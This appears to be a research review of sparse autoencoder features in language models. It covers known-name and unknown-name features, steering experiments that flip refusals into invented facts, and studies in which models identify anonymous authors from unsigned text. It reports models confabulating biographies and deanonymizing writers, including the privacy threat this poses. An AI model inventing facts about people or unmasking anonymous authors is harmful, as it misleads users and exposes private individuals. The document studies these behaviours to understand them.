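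Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the researchers chose because unstable features activate less often. Labels for unstable features also mentioned a fragment of a word more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable features), so an unstable feature labelled with a person's name may well be responding to a few letters of that name.

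The directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. Similarly, any two perpendicular arrows on a sheet of paper can be combined to reach every point on it. One SAE might learn separate directions for Franklin and Wilkins, and another might learn two different mixtures of them. Both would capture the information, but only the first would give a researcher a feature to label "Rosalind Franklin".

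Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and built a new SAE from them. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Researchers could use the same approach to check a person feature, but they would need to train several SAEs.

Changing the dictionary size causes similar disagreements. Leask and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "make sure" in a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features. The closest feature in an SAE half that size had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE reconstructed the activations for this phrase noticeably worse. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the online notes on Anthropic's paper compare lists of safety-related features and find counterparts in the 34M dictionary for only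 7 of 22 features from the 1M dictionary. But Anthropic's lists may well be incomplete, and one reader gave 80% odds that a proper search would find at least some of the missing features.

### Can SAEs be made to agree?

An SAE is identifiable if repeated training always gives nearly the same features with nearly the same strengths. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this requires more than agreement on the dictionary. Suppose the directions of features A and B have the same sum as those of C and D. An SAE can then describe one activation as A plus B or as C plus D, with equal accuracy and sparsity. The paper proves that some dictionaries allow this ambiguity even when the SAE uses every feature. Two researchers could therefore have the same Franklin feature in their dictionaries and still disagree about whether it is active on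 a given sentence.

The paper also proves that two SAEs must nearly agree if their reconstructions are accurate enough, the features active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular, and the features occur in varied enough combinations. The last condition rules out two features that always appear together, so the result might not apply to people who are usually named together, such as Watson and Crick.

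In practice, standard TopK SAEs differ a lot from run to run. On Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token, two runs had an overlap of 0.398 (the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either), or about 23 of the 40. Allowing features to have negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.631, or about 31 of 40, but made the reconstructions slightly worse. A negative strength makes sense for a feature that represents a pair of opposites like hot and cold, but its meaning is unclear for a feature that stands for a person, such as Rosalind Franklin.

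Nelson and colleagues also tried an encoder that works out the strengths in several steps. On artificial data, this brought the overlap to 0.997. On Pythia, it gave the best reconstructions of any version, but its overlap was only 0.375, lower than the standard SAE's. They suspect the training process causes the remaining difficulty.

### Features in random networks

Even a feature that reappears in every run might not reflect anything the language model has learned. Heap and colleagues got plausible labels from random networks, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite this result as a reason to run the last test in the table.

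In a network with random weights, a "Franklin" feature could respond just to the token. Random attention layers also mix in a little of the preceding token, so the feature could respond to "Rosalind Franklin" and not to "Benjamin Franklin". But a random network hasn't learned to connect "her disappearance" in 1937 with Amelia Earhart, and it can't answer a question about where Kobe Bryant played. Activation on passages that never name the person, and ablations that change factual answers, are therefore much better evidence that a feature stands for that person than a high label score is.

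### Detecting a known person with a linear probe

Someone who only wants to know whether a text is about Franklin may not need an SAE. They could train a linear probe on the model's activations for passages that are about her and passages that aren't. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognizing which historical figures were politicians and which sport an athlete played. For the SAE approach, the researchers trained a classifier on the features that differed most between the two classes. This classifier beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of the tasks.

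SAEs showed no overall advantage even in difficult conditions where they had been expected to do better, such as very few examples, uneven classes or wrong labels. When the SAE classifier could use features from every token instead of just the last, its success rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

SAE features also performed poorly on unfamiliar text. One feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room", where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the text into French, the score dropped to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic reports that its features for people respond in many languages, but this example shows why each one needs checking.

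The labels could be badly wrong. One feature was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere with a score of 0.989.

Defenders usually reply that SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe for Franklin requires labelled passages, so a researcher has to think of her first. An SAE needs no labels, so it could reveal that a model represents someone the researcher has never heard of. Kantamneni and colleagues say their results are not a wholesale critique of SAEs, and they accept that an SAE can separate many features where a probe finds only one broad direction.

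Their own study contains two small discoveries of this kind. One feature seemed to misclassify examples in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, until the researchers read the sentences and saw that many of the collection's labels were wrong. Another feature distinguished AI-written text from human text by responding to punctuation, because the AI texts in its dataset ended with a full stop more often. Ordinary probes could also reveal both problems, but the researchers noticed them first in the SAE features.

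## How do features affect whether a model says it knows a person?

Most people appear in text too rarely to have their own feature in existing dictionaries, but users still ask chat models about them. The model can give correct facts, invent some, or say that it doesn't know. Some SAE features respond to whether a name is familiar, regardless of whose it is. Several groups have tested whether these features affect which of these answers the model gives.

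### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest, so their data leave out many people whom a model knows only slightly. They also accept that some labels are wrong, because a model can guess a fact correctly, or know an entity but miss the chosen facts.

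They then measured how often each feature was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The difference between the two fractions is the feature's separation score. For example, a feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7 for detecting unknown names. In the 2B model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

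A feature could score well overall just by responding to famous athletes, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens. In the 2B model, this gave a known-entity feature in layer 13, which is active on "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-entity feature in layer 15, which is active on "Michael Joordan". The two features also distinguish the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected.

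Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the test on 800 entities that had not been used to choose the features. The known-entity feature scored 0.874 at telling the two groups apart and the unknown-entity feature scored 0.745, where guessing would score 0.5. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found the same pattern in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. That model's best feature, also from its middle layers, scored 0.814. A linear probe scored 0.887, but the difference could be due to chance.

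### Steering towards refusals and invented answers

Ferrando and colleagues next turned their sentences into questions for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and counted refusals, meaning replies in which the model declines to answer because it lacks information. They steered the model by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation.

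Turning up the unknown-entity feature brought refusals close to 100% for all four types of entity, and the model even refused to give LeBron James's birthplace. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could produce invented facts. The unmodified model refused to give a birth date for the player Wilson Brown, since no such player exists. With the known-entity feature turned up, it called him a professional baseball player and gave his birthday as 1 August 1994.

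The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. The Gemma SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not been taught when to refuse, so Ferrando and colleagues suspect that chat training reused a signal the base model already had.

The features could work through attention. Some attention heads in the later layers copy facts from the last token of a name to the point where the model gives its answer, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names, and turning up the known-entity feature increased it. The features may therefore affect how well the model retrieves facts, as well as whether it refuses.

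The features had much less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked about an unknown entity, as in "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", the model leaned towards "yes" even without steering. Turning up the known-entity feature made "yes" slightly more likely.

*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) also reports directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities, and shows that steering along them changes a model's behavior. Steering has to run every time the model answers, so *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that builds the benefit into the model.

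### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a famous name and an invented one. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes as a more interpretable stand-in for the model's MLP layers. An SAE rebuilds the activation it reads, whereas the cross-layer transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts what that layer and later ones will add to the residual stream. Researchers can use these predictions to estimate how one feature influences another.

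Without the chat format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable guess for a text predictor, since the name of a sport nearly always comes next. In a chat, Haiku instead apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
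2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. The question also activates features for naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the reply begins with "I apologize".
4. If the name is "Michael Jordan", features for Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features. Both groups suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

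Refusal is thus the default, and a familiar name switches it off. To test this account, the researchers turned groups of features up or down in Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues report these probabilities for the first token of the answer:

| Name in the question | Change | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of a refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
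| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | Refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | Basketball 99% |

All but the last of the eight rows fit the account. In that row, activating the "unknown name" features should have caused a refusal but didn't, and activating them more strongly only broke the model. These features are active on last names in general, and their label comes from their role in the circuit. The changes also had to be very large compared with normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They chose these examples because the method worked on them, as it did on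 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Turning up the "known answer" features made Haiku give an invented answer for Batkin's sport, but the answer was chess, which has nothing to do with Jordan. An informal experiment on the base model of Gemma 2 2B, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, had a different result because it used features specific to Jordan. Adding 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin, at twice their normal strength, raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. At five times normal strength, the predictions stopped making sense. The two results suggest that one set of features can allow an answer while another supplies its content. However, the Gemma experiment doesn't show that the model relies on these features for Jordan, since ablating 4,697 random features weakened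 the correct answer about as much as ablating the Jordan ones.

### A familiar name with missing facts

If a familiar name is enough to switch off the refusal, a model may answer a question about someone it recognizes even when it lacks the fact it needs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

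Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy, and none was active for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku refuse the question about Karpathy. Activating them for Batson at +5× made Haiku describe him as a researcher with several papers, but it still didn't name one. At +15×, it called him an American author and credited him with a work on business ethics called "The Batson Principle".

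Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that such errors can occur when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. That is a plausible explanation for false statements about people who are only slightly known, but it doesn't fit the Karpathy example. Haiku evidently connected him with deep learning, and in one of the published responses it corrected itself and named a paper he did write. So a model can know a good deal about a person and still get a particular fact wrong.

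Conversely, a model can fail to recall a fact it has when the prompt uses an unfamiliar name. Che and Li asked Gemma about the same entities under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole activation from the common name into the prompt with the rare one recovered 10.6 points of this gain, but copying only the strength of the known-entity feature recovered none. The feature does respond more strongly to the common name, but this doesn't seem to be what lets the model recall the facts.

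A model that recognizes a name can still answer incorrectly, so it might have a separate signal for doubt about its answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one by comparing correct and incorrect answers from an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, leaving out refusals. The feature that best separated the two, with a score of 0.732, was active just before the answer. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "was not disclosed". They could test it only on films, cities and songs, because this model refused almost every question about players.

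Models also differ in how often they refuse to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how well a panel of models recognizes people. On average, the models refused more often for people they recognized less, but some never refused and produced a confident biography every time. An answer from one of these models isn't enough to show that it recognized the name, so the study counts recognition only when the answer contains a true fact about the right person.

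### Does the model normally rely on these features?

The steering experiments used activations far larger than any that occur in ordinary text, so they might have caused refusals through a route the model never normally uses. Che and Li tested this possibility on the same two Gemma features. They first confirmed the original result. Strongly steering the unknown-entity feature from the name to the end of the prompt raised the refusal rate on 400 questions from 33% to 79%.

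On another 400 questions, they then changed only the feature's strength on the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Setting it to the extreme value reached in the published steering raised them by 12 points.

In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied each feature's strength from one to the other. Gemma refused questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's strength into the questions about known entities accounted for only 12% of this difference, or about 3 points. If the feature were responsible for the difference, copying it should have accounted for nearly all of it. The known-entity feature accounted for 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

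This is a serious problem for the idea that either feature alone controls refusals. Familiarity could still play a role, since the model could represent it with many features. When Che and Li replaced the SAE feature with a direction calculated from the average activations for known and unknown names, copying its value accounted for 27% of the difference in Gemma and 89% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in Llama, removing the unknown-entity value reduced the difference by only 7%, so the model probably has other ways to reach a refusal.

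The tests also changed only one token in one layer. Che and Li found that removing a separate direction, the one for refusing instructions, lowered refusals by about 5 points when they removed it at a single token and layer, but by 45 points when they removed it everywhere at once. This may help explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw such a large effect when they removed the unknown-entity direction from all the weights.

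Other studies have found that a feature can detect unfamiliar names without controlling the answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about real and invented entities in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused. Many of the invented names, such as "Norlandia", look made up, so a detector could be responding partly to spelling. However, the output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, so the model's signal seems to reflect degrees of familiarity.

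Vicentino likewise found that steering a single feature in Qwen3.6-27B didn't make the model's refusals match its knowledge more closely. Ablating 200 features together had a clear effect, but a check of the answers showed that it was harmful. For known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

The circuit in Haiku may not be typical either. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It compared the logit of the most likely token that begins an answer with that of the most likely token that begins an "I don't know". The difference between the two logits usually varied between answerable and unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which were which. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the answer token still had the higher logit. In one example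 from Qwen 3.5 4B, it was higher by 3.25, which made the answer token about 26 times as likely as the "I don't know" token.

In these models, components in the earlier layers increasingly shifted the output towards answering. Later components shifted it towards "I don't know", but often too weakly to reverse the earlier effect. In Haiku, by contrast, refusal was the default and recognition had to overcome it. The two studies used different models and very different questions. Most questions in the larger study had no definite answer or lacked a passage needed to answer them, so it is unclear whether the same models would treat an unknown person's name this way.

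## Do models have features for authors, and not only for people who are written about?

Chat models can recognize some people from their writing, even when the text is unsigned and says nothing about them. Their activations must therefore contain information that identifies the author at some point before the answer. But we can't conclude from this that a model has features for authors like the ones Claude 3 Sonnet has for people it reads about.

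### Recognizing the writer of an unsigned text

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Claude Opus 4.7 who had written a 125-word excerpt from her unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. Claude named Piper. She reports in her article for The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, that Claude gave the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, which bypasses the chat app and its user settings. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier.

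Some of these texts contained clues besides style. The essay, for example, was about competitive debating, which Piper had also written about in public. Claude's explanations didn't help her work out which clues it had used. One was that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts.

Other writers got similar results. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name the columnist Megan McArdle, and fewer words of a eulogy for her mother. In *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Ben Werdmüller describes pasting a few paragraphs of an essay into an account with no connection to him. Claude named him, but one of its reasons was the essay's view of the open social web, so it may have identified him by topic.

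Claude did worse with people who have published little, and couldn't identify any of Piper's friends who don't write much under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed two other members of the group, both close friends of hers. It had apparently picked up a style the group shares but couldn't tell its members apart.

The next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often. It never correctly named one blogger whom Opus 4.7 could usually name. It named a better-known writer from 500 words of one post, but its first twenty guesses for another post by the same writer were all wrong. It could have become worse at the task or just less likely to attempt it.

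These are all informal tests that writers ran on their own text. The writers knew the right answer, could try several prompts, and were probably more likely to publish a success than a failure.

### A test on 18,677 texts

A much larger test has since confirmed the ability. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time, with no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the author's writing. Most of the texts were 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of their writers had been public, so the models can't have memorized the answers.

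| Model | Reviewers named correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% |

As in the informal tests, success depended on how much a person had published. Fable gave the right username for 69% of recent Reddit comments by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, but for only 2% of comments by people with none.

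Refusals depended heavily on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the API. Such differences could explain some of the conflicting reports about Opus 4.8.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had already used language models to link pseudonymous accounts, but with a very different method. Their system extracts personal details from a user's posts, searches a database for people who match, and compares the best candidates. This is a serious threat to privacy, but it is weaker evidence about what a model's activations contain, because the system can look up information that the model lacks.

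### Style, topic and familiarity

A model could name an author by knowing who works on a topic, without recognizing anyone's style. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 new research papers. Given five keywords and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. Given the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. Given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right 76% of the time. So the topic and main idea are often enough. Style may explain some of the improvement with the full text, but the full text also contains more technical detail and more references, sometimes to the author's own work.

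The researchers also had Gemini rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. For a set of private reviews by six researchers, this reduced the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Gemini at naming the author from about 41% to about 15%, so wording mattered a great deal, but it mattered much less for famous novelists. Of 34 stories by authors it knew very well, Opus named the author of 32 before the rewriting and of 27 or 28 afterwards. A feature that helps identify an author might therefore respond to their subjects or plots rather than to their prose.

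A model's familiarity with a person's name is a good predictor of whether it can recognize their writing. The researchers asked each model to rate its familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable identified the writer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0.

Recognizing a person's name and recognizing their writing are different abilities. In a set of 565 Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5 rated 385 usernames as familiar but identified only 166 of those accounts from their comments. It also identified 31 accounts whose usernames it did not rate as familiar. So a feature that responds to a username, like the known-entity features in Gemma, may not respond to that user's comments.

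Some of the signal that identifies an author may not exist until the model starts to reason. For very familiar Reddit users, Fable's accuracy was 88% at the lowest reasoning effort and 89% at the highest, which looks like immediate recognition. For slightly familiar users, it rose from 8% to 38% between the same two settings. The model may infer these users' identities step by step from separate clues, and an SAE applied to the comment alone might find only features for those clues.

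### What the activations contain

Several studies have looked for signs of authorship inside models. Sarfati, Moller and Liu (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, compared the activations for excerpts of 10 to 100 tokens from different novels. The novels formed separate groups, and books by the same author overlapped much more than books by different authors. This overlap is consistent with activations encoding an author's style, but it could also come from the settings, themes and period that an author's novels tend to share.

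With published novels, a model might also recognize the book itself. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) found that model families differ in how much they rely on style and on memory of the source. In the model it examined most closely, small syntactic choices and an author's use of words in context mattered more for recognizing an author than for recognizing a genre.

In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic more carefully. They studied encoders, which turn a passage into lists of numbers for comparison instead of continuing it. The models had to match passages from different papers by the same group of researchers, and the wrong answers were passages by other people in the same field.

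All their trained models started from the same encoder and used the same training data, but they differed mainly in how they compared two passages. One averaged the activations of all tokens in each passage and compared the averages, while another compared the passages token by token. The token-by-token model found 49% of the matching passages among its first 20 results, compared with 12% for the averaging model.

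The researchers then trained linear probes to read nine kinds of style information from the activations, including word length, punctuation and the frequency of words such as "the". The probes worked equally well on both models, and on a third model that nobody had trained to recognize authors. So the style information was present before any training to recognize authors, and the better model made better use of it. Finding an SAE feature for an author's punctuation likewise doesn't show that the model uses punctuation to recognize the author.

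To find where the models use the signal, Kulumba and colleagues copied activations, one layer at a time, from a passage by the right authors into a run on a passage by someone else. By their measure, the signal was in place by layer 10 of the averaging model, but not until layer 16 of the token-by-token model. These numbers are hard to interpret because, if the researchers copied the activations of every token, the rest of the run should have been the same whichever layer they chose.

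### Gwern's proposal for an author profile

An author signal could be spread over many features. The writer Gwern suggests a way to collect them in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, where "truesight" means a model's ability to infer facts about an author from a text. It is a proposal, with no experimental results. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect many texts by one author on different topics.
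2. Run each text through a language model and use an SAE to list the active features.
3. Discard the features that change with the topic, and keep those that are active in most of the texts.
4. Treat the remaining features as the author's profile, and switch them on to make the model write like that author.

The profile doesn't need a feature for the individual author, so the method could work for people too obscure to have one. The method also doesn't need labels for the features.

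Here is how the third step might work for Rosalind Franklin, with made-up features:

| Feature | Coal paper | DNA paper | Virus paper | In the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Active | Inactive | Inactive | No |
| X-ray diffraction | Active | Active | Active | Yes |
| British spelling | Active | Active | Active | Yes |
| End of a sentence | Active | Active | Active | Yes |

The coal feature drops out, as intended, but the diffraction feature is about her subject, and the last feature would be in every author's profile. A researcher would also need to compare her papers with those of other British crystallographers and remove whatever they have in common. Features for a website's formatting could enter a profile in the same way if all of an author's texts came from one site. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, an apparent detector of AI writing turned out to respond to full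 stops, which shows how easily this kind of mistake can happen.

The method also assumes that the SAE captures the author signal. That signal could instead be in the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or it could arise only in later layers.

Gwern also proposes measuring how useful the author signal is to the model. Researchers would switch on author X's profile while the model predicts a text by author Y, and see how much worse its predictions become. Gwern gives 0.01 bits per character as a possible result. Over 1,000 characters, that would add up to 10 bits, so the model would assign the text a probability about a thousand times lower (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

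Switching on any large set of features will probably make predictions worse, whether or not they belong to the wrong author. A fairer measure would compare two profiles on the same text:

cost of the wrong profile = L(Y's text with X's profile) − L(Y's text with Y's profile)

Here L is the model's average loss in bits per character, so a higher L means worse predictions. X and Y should also write about similar subjects. Otherwise, the increase in L might only show that a cook's profile is bad for predicting text about physics.

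There is good evidence that prediction loss can reveal an author. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate model on each author's works and checked which one predicted a new text best. This identified the author every time. Models trained on only content words, or only function words such as "of" and "the", still captured differences between authors, but models trained on only parts of speech barely distinguished most authors. However, this method uses a whole model to capture each author's style, so it doesn't show that a list of SAE features could identify an author.

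Gwern also suggests switching on a profile and asking the model where it is from, assuming the answer will be its best guess about the author. This works only if the features that are active when a model reads an author's text also make it write as that author. Desai and colleagues offer some indirect support for a link between reading and writing. They gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum for each of the 565 Reddit accounts, had it write two comments in that account's style, and then asked it who had written them.

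| Accounts | Number | Opus named the account from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar name, not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Unfamiliar name, identified | 31 | 16% |
| Unfamiliar name, not identified | 149 | 0% |

Opus was much better at imitating the users it could recognize, so it may use some of the same information to recognize and imitate them. But Opus also judged its own imitations, and it could have recognized a caricature that no human reader would accept. The experiment also didn't look at activations.

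### Two translators of the same novel

The closest published experiment to Gwern's proposal is about translators. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used seven novels in seven languages, including *Pinocchio* and *Crime and Punishment*, each with two professional translations into English. Both translators of a novel worked from the same paragraphs, so their versions differ only in wording, which is almost never true of texts by two ordinary authors.

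The researchers first trained a classifier for each novel to tell apart its two translators and a machine translation. Accuracy ranged from 77% for the Japanese novel to 99% for the Chinese one, compared with about 33% for guessing. So the translators have recognizable styles, at least within a single book.

They then applied a linear probe to two Gemma 2 models. Each prompt contained 20 example translations, either by a human or by the model itself, and the probe used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model began its own translation. In the middle layers, the probe predicted with about 95% accuracy whether that translation would look human or machine-made. But it treated both human translators as one class, so it didn't test whether the activations distinguish between them.

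To find features for a particular translator, the researchers ran the model on two versions of 20 paragraphs, the translator's and a machine translation. They ranked the SAE features by mutual information, which measures how well a feature's strength indicates which version the model was given. A feature that is active on all 20 human versions and none of the machine ones scores 1 bit, the maximum, and one that behaves the same on both scores 0. They selected 40 features this way, some typical of the translator and others of the machine.

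When the model translated new paragraphs, the researchers set these features to their usual values for the translator's versions and amplified the change fivefold. They compared this with putting 20 of the translator's paragraphs in the prompt. The table gives the classifier's average probability for the desired translator, with the probability for either human translator in brackets.

| Model | No examples | 20 examples in the prompt | 40 SAE features |
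|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10% (21%) | 24% (37%) | 27% (39%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% (15%) | 31% (48%) | 33% (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% (24%) | 32% (58%) | 31% (59%) |

The features worked about as well as the examples, and translation quality stayed roughly the same. But much of the effect was a shift towards human translation in general. If the features carried no information about the particular translator, the desired one should get about half of the probability assigned to human translators. In the two Gemma models, the share was around 70%, so the features captured something about the individual translator. In Llama, it was only 53%.

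This is partly because of how the researchers chose the features. They compared each translator with a machine, so a feature that both translators share could rank just as high as one that only the desired translator has. Comparing the two translators directly would be a better way to find features specific to one translator. Llama was also at a disadvantage because an SAE was available for only one of its layers. Simpler methods that changed its activations without an SAE did better, with 36% and 38% for the desired translator.

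The classifier is also an imperfect measure of style. When the researchers amplified the features up to 150 times, it classified some of the translations as human with near certainty, although the text was mostly nonsense.

The experiment includes only one novel by each translator, so it can't show whether the same features would be active in another book by that translator, as Gwern's method requires. The researchers also didn't say what the 40 features stand for. The features could stand for habits, such as older vocabulary or longer sentences, that many translators share in different combinations.

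### Features for writing habits, but none for a named author

Some SAE features respond to particular kinds of writing. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books. They then used an SAE with 82,944 features to look for those related to storytelling. They started with a list of 1,632 patterns in the model's own stories, searched for features that were active on each pattern, and tested whether those features changed the next word.

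They kept six features. The strongest is active in passages that raise the stakes with danger, rival factions or difficult choices. Removing it lowered the score of fitting words relative to alternatives by 0.85 logits on average, and the effect was in the expected direction in 79% of 24 tests. A feature for secrets and uncanny clues was much less convincing. Its average effect was 0.02 logits, and it was in the expected direction in 44% of 32 tests.

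A high-stakes feature could be part of a thriller writer's profile, but also of many other writers' profiles. The search was designed to find patterns in stories, not differences between authors, so it could easily have missed a feature for the style of one novelist in the training data. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also studies SAE features for style, along with self and emotion, across different models.

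As of December 2026, researchers appear not to have tied any published SAE feature to a named author's style. The published features for people respond to mentions and descriptions of those people, and nobody seems to have tested the features on unsigned text by the same people.

Joyce Carol Oates would be a good subject for a test of author features. Desai and colleagues gave Fable a new story by Oates, published after the model's training data ended, and it named her with 93% confidence. It cited her habits of dropping the subject of a sentence and of starting sentences with "For", along with the story's theme. The model might represent these as separate features and combine them only when asked for a name, or it might have one feature that is active throughout her fiction.

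To find out, a researcher could compare four kinds of text: unsigned stories by Oates, essays about her by others, stories by other writers on similar themes, and her own stories rewritten to hide her style. A feature for mentions of Oates should be active only on the essays. A feature for her style should be active on her original stories and weaker or inactive on the other three. If the feature for mentions is also active on her original stories, the model connects her prose with information about her as a person.

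The researcher would need to record the activations while the model reads the text, before it is asked about the author. Otherwise, a feature might be active only because the model is about to write "Joyce Carol Oates", like the features for first names that Munigety found in GPT-2.

It may be hard to find a suitable model. Fable and Opus are the best at recognizing authors, but Anthropic hasn't released their activations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model that Desai and colleagues tested on human authors, named just 5% of the ICML reviewers. The open models with published SAEs are mostly much smaller, so they may recognize only a few very famous authors. When those authors' older works are used, it is hard to tell whether a model recognizes the style or remembers the text.

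## What happens when one feature is turned up, and how does that compare with prompting?

Anthropic hasn't published a steering result for any of its person features, so the evidence about what a single feature can do comes from steering features for other concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In most of these experiments, the researchers could have got a similar answer by asking the model for it, which makes prompting the natural comparison.

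### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues steer Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping, which means holding one feature at a fixed value while the model runs. They first split the activation x into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, which is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct:

x = (b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …) + error

They then replace the strength of one feature, fᵢ, with a value c of their choice. All the other terms stay the same, including the error, so the only change is that fᵢdᵢ becomes cdᵢ. The new activation is

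x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

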